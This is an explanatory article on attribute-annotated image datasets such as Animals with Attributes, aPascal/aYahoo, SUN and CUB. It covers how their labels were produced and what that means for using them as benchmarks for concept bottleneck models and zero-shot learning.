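# Attribute-annotated image datasets and their reuse as concept benchmarks

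## What are attribute datasets, and what is a concept benchmark?

An attribute dataset is a collection of images labeled with properties, such as "has wing", "striped" or "natural light", as well as categories, such as "bird", "zebra" or "beach". The best-known ones are Animals with Attributes (AwA), the paired sets aPascal and aYahoo, the SUN Attribute Database of scenes, and Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which computer-vision researchers built between 2009 and 2012. Interpretability researchers, who try to make a model's predictions understandable to people, later adopted some of them as concept benchmarks, which are standard tests for models that explain a prediction through human-readable properties. What such a test measures depends a good deal on who assigned the labels and whether that person was looking at the picture.

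### Three labels for one photograph

Suppose CUB contains a photograph of a crow on a branch, with leaves covering its legs. The labelling steps in this example are the ones used for CUB.

Each picture in the dataset described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011) has a species label, such as "crow". Wah, Branson and colleagues collected pictures of 200 bird species by searching the photo site Flickr, then had several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, check each picture.

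The photograph also has attributes that a worker judged by looking at it. The worker answered 28 questions about the bird, each with a fixed list of answers (belly colour has 15). Written as yes-or-no statements, the possible answers come to 312 binary attributes. The worker also gave each answer a certainty score, which Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe as a four-step scale from not visible to definite, so the worker could record that the legs were out of sight. These are instance-level labels, which are attribute values that somebody assigned to one image after looking at it.

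Concept models usually train on attribute labels that are produced differently. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) pooled the workers' answers by species and took a majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs have black wings, every crow photograph gets "black wings". Under the same rule, the bird behind the leaves can get "black legs" because other crows had them. An attribute value assigned once to a class and copied to every image of it is called a class-level label.

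Saralajew and colleagues show a CUB photograph whose labels, copied from the species, include a leg colour and a size that nobody could have determined from the picture. Another photograph shows only the bird's head, yet the worker who annotated it marked attributes of the body and tail, so labels from someone who looked at the picture are not necessarily correct either. Researchers who run user studies with CUB have had to work around the copied labels. The user study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) asked participants about two species of sparrow and used only photographs in which every relevant body part was clearly visible. With other photographs, participants could not have checked the model's statements about the bird.

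An attribute is a describable property of an object or scene. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) uses shapes ("is cylindrical"), parts ("has wheel") and materials ("is furry"). *The SUN Attribute Database* (Patterson, Xu and colleagues, 2014) includes lighting, spatial layout and the functions of a place, such as cooking or playing. An attribute need not be visible. Patterson, Xu and colleagues told their workers to mark a function if it was likely to occur in the scene, whether or not anyone in the picture was doing it.

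In interpretability research, a concept is a human-readable property that a model predicts, or that people use to explain its prediction. In these datasets, the concepts are the attributes. Other datasets have other kinds of concepts. For example, Koh and colleagues also tested their models on knee X-rays, where the concepts are findings such as bone spurs. Some attributes in the older literature would not qualify as concepts. Farhadi and colleagues supplemented their named attributes with 1,000 "discriminative" ones, each of which splits the data into two groups, such as cats and dogs in one and sheep and horses in the other. These attributes helped the classifier, but they have no names that a person could read as an explanation.

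An attribute vector is the list of all attribute values for one image or one class. For a CUB photograph, it consists of 312 zeros and ones. Most species in CUB have about 60 photographs, which can each have a different vector with instance-level labels but all share one with class-level labels. Class-level labels therefore don't record differences between male and female or young and adult birds of the same species.

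### The datasets and their first uses

These datasets were made for recognising and describing what is in images, not for explanation. Farhadi and colleagues wanted recognition to move from naming to describing, so that a program could report that a dog is spotty, or say something useful about an animal it has no name for. They added aYahoo because its classes resemble those of aPascal but combine the attributes differently. The correlation between wheels and metal is 0.71 in aPascal but only 0.17 in aYahoo, so a classifier that has learned "metallic" in place of "wheel" will do badly on aYahoo. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used AwA for zero-shot learning, which means recognising classes that have no training images from a description of their attributes. In the standard split, as described in *Zero-Shot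 Learning* (2017), a program learns from 40 animal classes and then has to recognise 10 others. Patterson and colleagues objected that a category name hides the variation inside a category, since a canyon, for example, may or may not have water. Wah and colleagues wanted to support fine-grained recognition, which means telling apart classes that look nearly alike, such as the many sparrows that even expert birdwatchers confuse. They also recorded the locations of 15 body parts in each image, because an attribute like a blue belly belongs to a part, and most earlier attribute datasets had no such locations.

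The table sets the collections side by side. Its last row is the version of CUB that Koh and colleagues prepared.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Classes | Attributes | Who supplied the attribute labels | Labels are per |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA | 2009 | 30,475 | 50 animals | 85 | People in earlier psychological research | class |
| AwA2 | 2017 | 37,322 | 50 animals | 85 | Same table as AwA | class |
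| aPascal / aYahoo | 2009 | roughly 12,000 labelled objects in aPascal | 20 / 12 objects | 64 | Mechanical Turk workers | object in an image |
| SUN Attribute Database | 2012 | 14,340 | 717 scenes | 102 | Mechanical Turk workers | image |
| CUB-200-2011 | 2011 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 312 | Mechanical Turk workers | image |
| CUB, processed version | 2020 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 112 | Majority vote over the workers' answers | class |

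For SUN, Patterson and colleagues give 707 categories in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they report labelling 20 scenes from each of 717 categories, which gives exactly 14,340 scenes. They took sample pictures from 707 categories when looking for attributes, which probably explains the slip. In aPascal the labelled unit is an object inside a bounding box, so one photograph can contribute several attribute vectors.

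The two animal sets differ from the rest in that their attribute values were not derived from their images. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) hosts both, and its page for the first, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), traces the values to a table that the psychologist Daniel Osherson and others published in 1991. The table has 85 numbers for each of the 50 classes, one per attribute, which express how strongly people associate the attribute with the animal. The makers of the second set, AwA2, could therefore replace every image without changing the table. They collected new, freely licensed pictures in 2016, and ISTA (2017) offers AwA2 as a drop-in replacement for the first set.

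### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues gave this design its present name and count the 2009 animal-recognition work of Lampert and colleagues among its forerunners. In their notation $x$ is the image, $c$ the list of its $k$ concepts and $y$ its class. A function $g$ turns the image into predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a function $f$ turns those into a predicted class, so that the whole model is

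$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

On CUB, $g$ is a deep image network with 112 outputs, and $f$ is a single linear layer that weights those outputs for each of the 200 species. The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because $f$ receives information about the image only through them.

Such a model gets two scores. Task accuracy is the share of images whose class it predicts correctly. Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs on which its prediction matches the dataset's label. The usual test portion of CUB, as listed in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), has 5,794 images, so task accuracy covers 5,794 predictions and concept accuracy, with 112 concepts, covers 648,928. The two scores can differ because a model may name the crow correctly but get its bill wrong, or get a single concept wrong and name another bird.

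The bottleneck also means that no choice of $f$ can separate two images of different classes if they have the same concept values. Farhadi and colleagues encountered this problem before the term CBM existed. Some cats and dogs in aPascal share every named attribute, and a simple classifier given the true attributes got only 74% of the classes right.

In return, the design allows intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept with a corrected value and letting the class prediction change. If the model wrongly predicts a blue wing for the crow and classifies the bird as a jay, someone can set "blue wing" to absent and "black wing" to present, and $f$ then predicts the species again from the corrected list. Koh and colleagues change all the colours of a part together because they assume a person would name the colour rather than answer a series of yes-or-no questions. In their experiments,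 a program rather than a person makes the corrections, using the dataset's labels. A model that predicts concepts and class in parallel from the image doesn't allow intervention, because editing its concepts doesn't change the predicted class.

To train a CBM, one needs images that have both a class label and concept labels. The clearest case is joint training, which minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

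The sum runs over the training images $i$. The term $L_Y$ penalises wrong class predictions and requires the class labels $y$, which are needed to train $f$. The terms $L_{C_j}$ penalise wrong concept predictions and require the concept labels $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of these concept terms. If $c$ is missing, the 112 intermediate outputs can represent anything that helps predict the species, and the model is an ordinary network whose internal values have no names.

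Koh and colleagues also train the two halves separately. Then $g$ needs only images labeled with concepts, and $f$ needs only lists of concepts labeled with classes. Scoring the finished model still requires both kinds of label on every test image, $y$ for task accuracy and $c$ for concept accuracy and interventions.

### From attribute dataset to concept benchmark

Few image collections have both class labels and attribute annotations, and making one is expensive. Patterson and colleagues gathered more than four million labels for SUN. For CUB, annotators answered 28 questions about each of 11,788 photographs, giving about 330,000 sets of answers. Koh and colleagues list the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of their method, and researchers with a new concept model have good reason to reuse an old dataset rather than commission labels. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB the standard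 visual benchmark for concept bottleneck models, and say this is because it combines species labels, attributes and part locations. CUB's availability may also have helped, since Koh and colleagues could not publicly release their knee X-rays.

A dataset can also meet the requirement with attributes annotated per class rather than per image, which takes less work. If each image has a class name and a table lists the attributes of each class, a program can look up a concept list for every image. AwA2 qualifies as a concept benchmark this way, although nobody annotated the attributes of its 37,322 images individually.

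To turn an attribute dataset into a benchmark, researchers choose a list of concepts, a split into training and test images, and the labels that count as correct. The choice of labels determines what concept accuracy means. If a model outputs "black legs" for the crow behind the leaves, it is right according to the class-level label but wrong according to the instance-level label from a worker who saw no legs and left the attribute unmarked. Published concept accuracies on CUB mostly use class-level labels, so a high value shows agreement with what is typical of the species, which may differ from what the photograph shows.

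This practice continues in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which uses CUB with the 112 class-level concepts and AwA2 with its class-level attributes. It also adds a reduced version of each to test models whose concept list is incomplete. Reduced CUB keeps 22 concepts, and reduced AwA2 keeps nine of the 85: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. A single photograph can show stripes but can hardly show that an animal is solitary, so a model that predicts "solitary" correctly has most likely recognised the kind of animal and inferred the habit from that.

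## Where do the labels in Animals with Attributes come from?

The attribute values in AwA, such as those for "solitary", come from psychology research in which people rated kinds of animals. The ratings date from around 1990, and Lampert and colleagues released the first AwA photographs in 2009, so the raters cannot have seen the dataset's images.

### Ratings for the study of reasoning

ISTA traces the table to "Default probability", a 1991 article by Osherson and four co-authors in *Cognitive Science*. The article uses the features that things share to explain the probabilities people assign when they have no frequencies to go by. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) show the sort of judgement that Osherson's group studied. Twenty participants rated 45 arguments, each with the premise that three mammals have some unnamed property and the conclusion that all mammals have it. The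 argument from cows, dolphins and squirrels scored 0.76, and the one from cows, horses and rhinos scored 0.17.

The likely reason is that cows, horses and rhinos are much alike, which makes them poor evidence about dolphins or squirrels. To test an explanation like this, a psychologist needs to measure how alike two animals are, and can do so with a table of features. If each animal has a row of ones and zeros, the simplest measure is the number of features on which two rows differ. People can fill in such a table from general knowledge about the animals, and photographs wouldn't help.

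According to the slides, people rated whether each of 48 animals had each of 85 features. They rated each kind of animal in general, such as elephants, so they could judge "timid" or "smelly" as readily as "gray".

The table works well for its original purpose. In *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning*, Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009) used a version with 50 animals to build a family tree that places animals with many shared features close together. They used the tree to predict how strong people would find the arguments in five sets, and the predictions had correlations of 0.85 to 0.96 with people's judgements. So the ratings are a good record of what people believe about animals, but this test doesn't show what is visible in any particular photograph.

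Animal features also come in clusters. In the slides' example, some animals swim, have fins and live in water, and a person who observes a few such features can often infer many others. The psychologists wanted to explain these clusters, among other things. In a concept benchmark, the clusters allow a model that has detected fins to predict "swims" and "lives in water" without further evidence from the picture.

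### From 48 animals to 50, and from strengths to yes or no

The table has 48 animals in the slides but 50 in AwA. It had reached its present size by 2006, when Charles Kemp, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues used it in "Learning systems of concepts with an infinite relational model". A readme for that paper's data, hosted by the University of Washington, describes the file "50animalbindat" as feature ratings "primarily collected by Osherson et al." Kemp and Tenenbaum describe their matrix in almost the same words, and thank Steven Sloman for sharing his copy of the 1991 data.

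"Primarily" implies that someone else supplied the remaining ratings. If those ratings cover only the two extra animals, they make up 170 of the table's 4,250 values, or 4%. The readme doesn't identify them, so AwA users can't tell from it which rows came from another source.

The sources also describe the scale differently. The slides mention ratings of *whether* an animal has a feature, while Lampert and colleagues say the table records *how strongly* people associate an attribute with an animal. AwA contains both continuous values and a yes-or-no version of them. Yongqin Xian and colleagues, who introduced AwA2 in *Zero-Shot Learning*, used the continuous values because earlier research had found that the yes-or-no values gave weaker results.

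Turning a strength into a yes or a no requires a cut-off. The University of Washington readme gives no rule for choosing one for the animals. For another dataset in the same collection, about relations between countries, it reports that Kemp's group split each continuous variable at its mean.

The choice of cutoff can change a label. Suppose people rate the association between elephants and "slow" at 30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average for "slow" across all animals in the table is 20. Elephants are then labeled slow if the cutoff is the attribute's mean, but not if it is fixed at 50. Under the first rule, "slow" stands for "more strongly associated with slowness than the average animal in the table", so adding more slow animals to the table could change the label for elephants.

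### What a photograph of an elephant can show

The MIT OpenCourseWare slides list the 25 features that the ratings assign to the elephant. The table below sorts them by whether a photograph could show them.

| Could a photograph show it? | Attributes marked for the elephant | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, if the body is in view | gray, hairless, tough skin, big, bulbous, long legs, tail, chewing teeth, tusks, muscle, four-legged | 11 |
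| Depends on the moment and the place | walks, inactive, vegetation, grazer, bush, jungle, ground, group | 8 |
| No | smelly, slow, strong, Old World, timid, smart | 6 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Chewing teeth are inside the mouth, and a viewer can judge size only if the picture contains something to compare the animal with. A photograph of a muscular animal arguably shows strength. But even on a generous count, fewer than half of the elephant's attributes describe its body, and several of the others describe its character or home continent.

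A photograph in AwA2 might show a young elephant standing alone in a river, facing the camera, with water up to its belly and reddish mud covering its skin. It would still carry all 25 labels, even though the water hides the legs and the body hides the tail. "Tusks" is false because they haven't grown yet. "Group" is false because the elephant is alone, and "bush" and "jungle" are also false if the banks are bare. The visible colour is closer to red than to gray, and nobody could tell from the picture whether this elephant is timid or how it smells.

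The list for elephants includes both "walks" and "inactive." Both can be true of elephants in general, since an elephant can walk at some times and rest at others. But a single photograph can hardly show both, so for almost any picture of an elephant, at least one of these labels has no visible basis.

A concept model gets credit for reporting tusks on the young elephant, just as it does for reporting the crow's hidden legs in CUB. But researchers cannot measure how often this happens on AwA, because the dataset has no second set of labels from people who looked at the images.

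### Why the labels worked for zero-shot learning

Lampert and colleagues had a purpose for which labels of this kind are reasonable. In zero-shot learning, the attributes only need to connect known animals with unknown ones. The team's best-known method, Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP), trains one classifier for each attribute on the class-level labels. For a new photograph $x$, the program then picks the class $c$ whose row in the table fits best, which Xian and colleagues write as

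$$f(x) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{c} \prod_{m=1}^{M} \frac{p(a_m^c \mid x)}{p(a_m^c)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of attributes, 85 for AwA, and $a_m^c$ is class $c$'s value for attribute $m$ in the table. The numerator is the probability of that value given the photograph, according to the attribute's classifier. The denominator is how common the value is among the training classes. If the photograph doesn't change the probability of the value, the fraction is 1 and the attribute has no effect on the choice of class.

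The classifier for "smelly" learns from photographs of animals that people rated smelly and animals that they didn't. It can't detect a smell, so it learns whatever visual features the smelly animals share, perhaps a coat or a typical background. If those features also distinguish an unknown animal, the classifier helps to name it. The score depends only on the name, so it doesn't reflect how well "smelly" describes what the classifier detected.

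A second method from the same group, Indirect Attribute Prediction (IAP), has no attribute classifiers at all. It first estimates how likely the photograph is to show each of the $K$ training animals, and then looks up their attributes:

$$p(a_m \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a_m \mid y_k)\, p(y_k \mid x).$$

If the program assigns a photograph a 70% probability of showing an elephant and a 30% probability of showing a rhinoceros, and the table marks elephants as timid and rhinos as not timid, IAP gives "timid" a probability of 0.7. It calculates this number only from the animal probabilities and the table. On the original AwA split, Xian and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy for IAP and 57.1% for DAP.

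### New photographs for the same table

The photographs in the first AwA were not licensed for public distribution, so ISTA instead offered six sets of pre-computed image features, which are lists of numbers that summarise each picture. Other researchers could test a new classifier on these features, but they couldn't run a new image network, which needs the pictures themselves. The dataset therefore became less useful as image networks improved quickly in the 2010s.

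Xian, Lampert and colleagues collected freely licensed photographs for AwA2 from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources, and made sure none was already in the original dataset. AwA2 has an average of 746 images per animal class, from 100 for the mole to 1,645 for the horse.

On ISTA's download page, the package with the unchanged attribute table is 32 kilobytes, while the images are 13 gigabytes. Copying the table's 4,250 values across all 37,322 images produces more than 3.1 million image-attribute labels. This number is a poor measure of the amount of human judgement behind the labels. A wrong or doubtful rating for the horse, for example, is copied to all 1,645 horse photographs.

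### Test animals that the networks already knew

While preparing AwA2, Xian and colleagues also found a fault in how researchers had been testing zero-shot learning. Programs were supposed to recognise the test animals from descriptions alone, but by then most took their image features from networks that had already been trained on labeled photographs of some of those animals. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled images. The usual training set is a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1,000 images per class. Six of the ten AwA test animals are among these classes: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.

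Lampert's team could not have foreseen the problem, because the standard split dates from 2009, before such networks were in common use. But the later results are hard to defend, because training the network that produces the features is part of training the whole system. An earlier version of *Zero-Shot Learning* called some published results flawed for this reason.

The corrected split keeps the numbers of training and test animals, but none of its test animals is among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Thirteen methods were tested on both splits with the same features, from a network called ResNet-101. Accuracy was calculated for each animal and then averaged, so an animal with few photographs counts as much as one with many. The table gives the results in percent for six of the methods.

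| Method | How it uses the attributes | AwA1, standard split | AwA1, corrected split | AwA2, standard split | AwA2, corrected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | One classifier per attribute | 57.1 | 44.1 | 58.7 | 46.1 |
| IAP | Looks them up from guesses about training animals | 48.1 | 35.9 | 46.9 | 35.9 |
| SSE | Describes images and classes as mixtures of training animals | 68.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
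| ALE | Learns a score for how well an image fits a class's attributes | 78.6 | 59.9 | 80.3 | 62.5 |
| SAE | Maps image features to attributes and back again | 80.6 | 53.0 | 80.7 | 54.1 |
| GFZSL | Predicts from the attributes what a class's image features look like | 80.5 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 63.8 |

All 13 methods lose accuracy on both sets. On AwA1 the losses range from 8.7 points for SSE to 27.6 points for SAE and average about 16. SAE has the highest accuracy on the standard split of AwA1 but ranks ninth on the corrected one, so a researcher comparing methods on the standard split could easily have chosen the wrong one.

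The fall in accuracy doesn't measure only how much the pretraining helped, because the two splits also use different test animals, and some are harder to classify than others. Xian and colleagues did find direct evidence that pretraining played a part, as all methods did better on the overlapping test classes than on the rest. The results on CUB also support this. Only one of its 50 test species, the indigo bunting, is among the ImageNet classes, and no method's accuracy changes by more than four points between the splits. On aPascal and aYahoo, however, seven of the 12 standard test classes overlap with ImageNet, but nine of the 13 methods do better on the corrected split. The choice of test classes evidently matters a lot when there are so few, and the same may be true of AwA, which has ten.

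Replacing the photographs changed accuracy much less than replacing the split. On the corrected splits, accuracy on AwA1 and AwA2 differs by at most three points for DAP, IAP, SSE, ALE and SAE, which supports ISTA's claim that AwA2 can stand in for AwA1. The difference is 4.5 points for GFZSL and 7.4 for SYNC. ISTA now asks researchers who use pretrained network features to report results only on the corrected split.

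## How were the object and scene datasets labelled image by image?

Workers labelled individual images in aPascal/aYahoo and SUN, so two photographs of dogs or beaches can have different attributes. For aPascal/aYahoo, Farhadi and colleagues gave a worker one object and a long list of attributes, whereas Patterson and colleagues, who started later, gave a SUN worker one attribute and 48 images.

### One object and a list of attributes

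Farhadi and colleagues built aPascal on PASCAL VOC 2008, a standard collection of photographs with a box around each object. The objects belong to 20 classes, such as person, cow, bus, sofa and potted plant. For each object, a worker on Mechanical Turk marked the attributes that applied. The experiments use 64 attributes, mostly shapes, parts and materials, such as "is 2D boxy", "has side mirror" and "has wood".

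A part attribute applies only if the part is visible. An aeroplane whose wings are outside the frame should therefore not be labelled "has wing", whereas the young elephant in AwA2 is labelled "tusks" whatever the photograph shows. Farhadi and colleagues used differences between an object and its class to make a program report what is unusual about the object. If an attribute is typical of the class but a reliable classifier doesn't find it, the program reports it as missing. The researchers checked 752 of these reports by hand, and 68.2% were correct. Of 951 reports of unexpected attributes, such as "skin" on a dining table, 47.3% were correct.

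The images in aYahoo come from Yahoo's image search and show 12 other classes: wolf, zebra, goat, donkey, monkey, statue of people, centaur, bag, building, jet ski, carriage and mug. *Attributes2Classname* (2017) reports 2,644 images. The attributes a classifier learns from aPascal also appear in these images, but in different combinations. For instance, a centaur has some parts of a person and some of a horse, and a carriage has wheels like a car's but may be made of wood.

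Endres, Farhadi and colleagues report in *The Benefits and Challenges of Collecting Richer Object Annotations* (2010) that labelling 15,980 objects cost only $559.30, including Amazon's commission. Each task paid three cents and took 42 seconds on average. The workers' list had 81 attributes, 17 more than the experiments used. If each task covered the whole list, workers spent about half a second per attribute.

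The number of tasks equals the number of objects, so most objects apparently had only one labeller each. Endres and colleagues intended a later dataset, CORE, as a replacement. They paid for 9,576 tasks on 3,192 objects, or three per object, and could settle disagreements by majority vote.

### How far the annotators agreed

Farhadi and colleagues measured how often different people gave the same answers about the same objects. Workers agreed with each other 84.1% of the time, and the authors, who had made the list, agreed with each other 84.3% of the time. Authors and workers agreed 81.4% of the time.

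The authors disagreed among themselves on about one answer in six, so careless workers can't explain all of this disagreement. Some of the questions are hard to answer from a photograph. Agreement was lower between the authors and the workers, which suggests that the two groups also understood some attributes differently. Farhadi and colleagues saw an advantage in using the workers' labels, because those labels didn't reflect the authors' own idea of each attribute.

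Endres and colleagues describe several causes of bad labels. Annotators shown one image and a list often missed obvious attributes, such as a cat being furry, and rare ones, such as a bottle being square. They also confused the names of parts, partly because many didn't speak English as a first language. Restricting the work to people in the United States reduced this problem but slowed the collection. Even careful annotators had difficulty labelling materials, since a photograph may not show whether a bottle is glass or clear plastic, or whether part of a car is plastic or painted metal.

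Longer instructions did not help much. For the task of outlining an object's parts, Endres and colleagues ended the instructions by asking annotators to write "I Understand the Directions" in the comment box. Only 20.47% did so, and they weren't noticeably more reliable than the rest.

These problems make a zero in the attribute vector hard to interpret. If "has leg" is unmarked for a horse, the legs may be outside the picture or behind a fence, or the worker may have overlooked them. For CORE, Endres and colleagues added an "unsure" box so that doubtful answers could be left out of training. They also suggested showing annotators several images and asking about the same attribute in each, which is how Patterson and colleagues labelled SUN.

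### Wheels and metal

Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee that a classifier learns the attribute it is named after. Most wheels in aPascal belong to cars, motorbikes, buses and trains, where they are surrounded by metal. A "wheel" classifier can therefore do well by detecting metal, and a test on other aPascal images won't reveal this because wheels and metal occur together there too.

Farhadi and colleagues tried to prevent the mistake by choosing which image features the classifier may use. Their program described each boxed object with 9,751 numbers, which record colours, textures, edges and small visual patterns in the whole box and in six parts of it. To choose features for "wheel", the program first looked at one class at a time. It compared cars with visible wheels to cars without them, using a logistic regression that minimises

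$$\sum_{i \in \text{cars}} \log\!\Big(1+\exp\big((1-2y_i)\,w^\top x_i\big)\Big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

$x_i$ is the list of features for car $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the car has the label "wheel" and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ contains one weight per feature. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero, so only a few features remain.

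Cars are metallic whether or not their wheels are visible, so features that detect metal help little in this comparison. The program repeated the procedure for other classes, such as motorbikes, buses and trains, and pooled the features it had kept. It then trained one wheel classifier on all the classes, using only the pooled features.

The table shows the correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" in the labels and in the predictions of classifiers trained on aPascal. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always occur together, and 0 would mean that knowing whether an object has one doesn't help predict whether it has the other. The last column illustrates each value with a simpler, made-up case in which half of all objects have wheels and half are metallic.

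| What the correlation describes | Correlation | Share of wheeled objects that would be metallic |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in aPascal | 0.71 | 86% |
| Labels in aYahoo | 0.17 | 59% |
| Predictions on aYahoo, all features | 0.56 | 78% |
| Predictions on aYahoo, selected features | 0.28 | 64% |

When the classifiers use all features, the correlation in their predictions on aYahoo is 0.39 higher than the true correlation. They reproduce much of the pattern in their training data, although the new images don't have it. Using selected features reduces the excess to 0.11, a drop of roughly 70%.

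This is an early demonstration that an attribute classifier can learn a correlate, something that usually accompanies the attribute. The experiment needed a second dataset in which the attributes co-occur differently, and Farhadi and colleagues had collected aYahoo partly for that purpose. They also examined which parts of an image the classifiers used. A "hair" classifier trained on all features could actually detect skin, while one trained on selected features could sometimes locate the right region. Researchers have since used both kinds of check to test concept models, with much stronger image networks.

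The correlation doesn't show whether the "wheel" classifier learned to detect metal, the "metallic" classifier learned to detect wheels, or both. Farhadi and colleagues plot the differences for other pairs of attributes, with a similar improvement, but give exact values only for this pair.

The selection improved tasks that depend on what the attributes mean. Accuracy in recognising new classes from a written list of attributes rose from 25.2% to 32.5%. The share of correct reports rose from 54.8% to 68.2% for missing attributes and from 24.5% to 47.3% for unexpected ones. A general decline in the classifiers might also have lowered their correlation, but it would not have raised these scores.

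The method needs labels that vary within a class. Class-level labels would mark every car as having a wheel, so the first comparison would have no cars without wheels, and the program could not select any features. The method therefore can't be used on AwA, or on the version of CUB in which all birds of a species share one attribute vector.

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, count the 2009 method as the only earlier attempt to separate named attributes in this way. They object that it needs expensive labels and relies on small samples. If few images in a class lack a given attribute, an irrelevant feature may distinguish them from the rest by chance.

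Their alternative trains all the attribute classifiers together and makes unrelated attributes compete for features. They sort the attributes into groups, such as colours and textures, and add this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\lVert w_d^{S_l} \big\rVert_2 .$$

The vector $w_d^{S_l}$ contains the weights that the attributes in group $S_l$ give to feature $d$. Once one attribute in a group uses a feature, the others in that group add less to the penalty when they use it too, but another group that uses it incurs a separate penalty. "Brown" and "red" can thus share colour features, while the penalty favours texture features for "furry" even if every furry animal in the training images is brown. Jayaraman and colleagues used existing hand-defined groups, although they note that a program could perhaps derive groups from text. The penalty doesn't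 help to separate two attributes in the same group.

### Finding 102 attributes for scenes

Farhadi and colleagues wrote their own list of attributes. Patterson and colleagues got most of theirs from Mechanical Turk workers, because it is less clear which attributes are worth mentioning for a scene than for an animal or a car.

The researchers began with one typical photograph from each of 707 scene categories and asked workers to describe each one freely. The descriptions mentioned materials, surface properties, functions, spatial layout and objects. To find attributes that distinguish scenes, the researchers then showed workers two groups of photographs and asked what was present in one group but absent from the other.

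With one photograph per group, workers named incidental details such as a treadmill or a yellow shirt, and with many, hardly any property was shared by a whole group and missing from the other. Two photographs per group worked best, and workers completed more than 6,000 of these comparisons.

Patterson and colleagues merged near-synonyms such as "dirt" and "soil" by hand and dropped attributes that workers had named in fewer than 1% of trials. They left out remarks about beauty, as well as objects, which were already labelled in the images. They added some layout attributes from earlier research that the workers had not mentioned. The final list has 102 attributes, of which 38 are materials and 36 are functions. The other 28 concern surfaces, lighting and layout, and include "glossy", "symmetrical" and "scary".

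The procedure favours attributes that help people tell scenes apart, and some of these have little to do with what is visible at a particular spot. "Praying" and "stressful" are on the list because people use them to distinguish a church from an office or a beach. A classifier may predict them well from the kind of place, as an AwA classifier can predict "solitary" from the kind of animal.

The list also includes attributes that tend to occur together, as wheels and metal do. Patterson and colleagues argue that a "golf" classifier can't simply learn "grass", because thousands of training images show grass where nobody could play golf. But they concede that the vegetation attributes, which include "trees", "foliage", "leaves" and "shrubbery", are too strongly correlated. *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition* (2018) makes a similar observation about "natural", since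 most of the natural scenes in SUN also contain vegetation. A larger dataset helps separate attributes that sometimes occur apart, such as golf and grass, but few photographs show foliage without leaves.

### Three votes per label

Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and clicked on those that had a given attribute. The attribute's definition and some example pictures stayed on the screen. Before starting, workers had to pass a quiz in which they picked the right definition and found images with the attribute.

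Many labels were still unreasonable, so Patterson and colleagues flagged workers whose average working time or number of clicks for an attribute was more than one standard deviation from the average. This caught people who had misunderstood the task and people who clicked at random, who tended to finish quickly. The researchers then reviewed some of the flagged work by hand. They paid workers whose answers were clearly wrong but kept their labels out of the dataset. Altogether, they discarded more than a million early labels.

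About 800 workers labelled the dataset in the first pass. Patterson and colleagues then chose 38 they trusted and had them label everything two more times. Nobody could label the same image for the same attribute twice, so each image-attribute pair has votes from three people. The trusted workers were paid five cents per grid plus a 10% bonus, up from the initial three cents.

To check single votes, the researchers graded about 600 random positive votes and 600 random negative ones. They found about 93% of each kind reasonable, meaning they would agree with the label. To check combined votes, they graded five positive and five negative scenes for each attribute. A positive label with two of three votes was reasonable about 95% of the time. Requiring all three votes would have left too few examples of rare attributes.

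These percentages are higher than the 84% agreement in aPascal, but they aren't directly comparable because Farhadi's group measured agreement by comparing two people's answers. The SUN researchers judged existing labels, and in a doubtful case a person may accept either answer as reasonable.

Even at 93%, workers would also miss many of the attributes present, because only 8% of the labels in SUN are positive. Suppose there are 1,000 single votes, 80 positive and 920 negative, and 7% of each kind are wrong. Then about 74 of the positive votes are right, and about 64 of the negative ones should have been positive. The workers would have found 74 of the 138 attributes present, or little more than half. This estimate is rough, but it fits Endres and colleagues' observation that annotators overlook things. Taking three votes helps only partly, since two of the three people have to notice the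 attribute.

In their classification experiments, Patterson and colleagues count an attribute as present if it has two or three votes and absent if it has none. They exclude images with one vote because these tend to be borderline. This makes the test labels more reliable but also the test easier, because it leaves out the images that people found hardest to judge.

Some of those split votes may be informative. Kovashka and Grauman (2015), in *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, argue that people can agree on an attribute's definition and still apply it differently. For example, someone who lives in the countryside might need to see more wilderness before calling a scene natural. They collected new labels on 2,086 SUN images for 12 attributes, including "cluttered", "soothing" and "open area", with an average of 195 workers per attribute. Workers saw a dictionary definition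 but no example pictures, and the researchers excluded those who answered repeated questions inconsistently.

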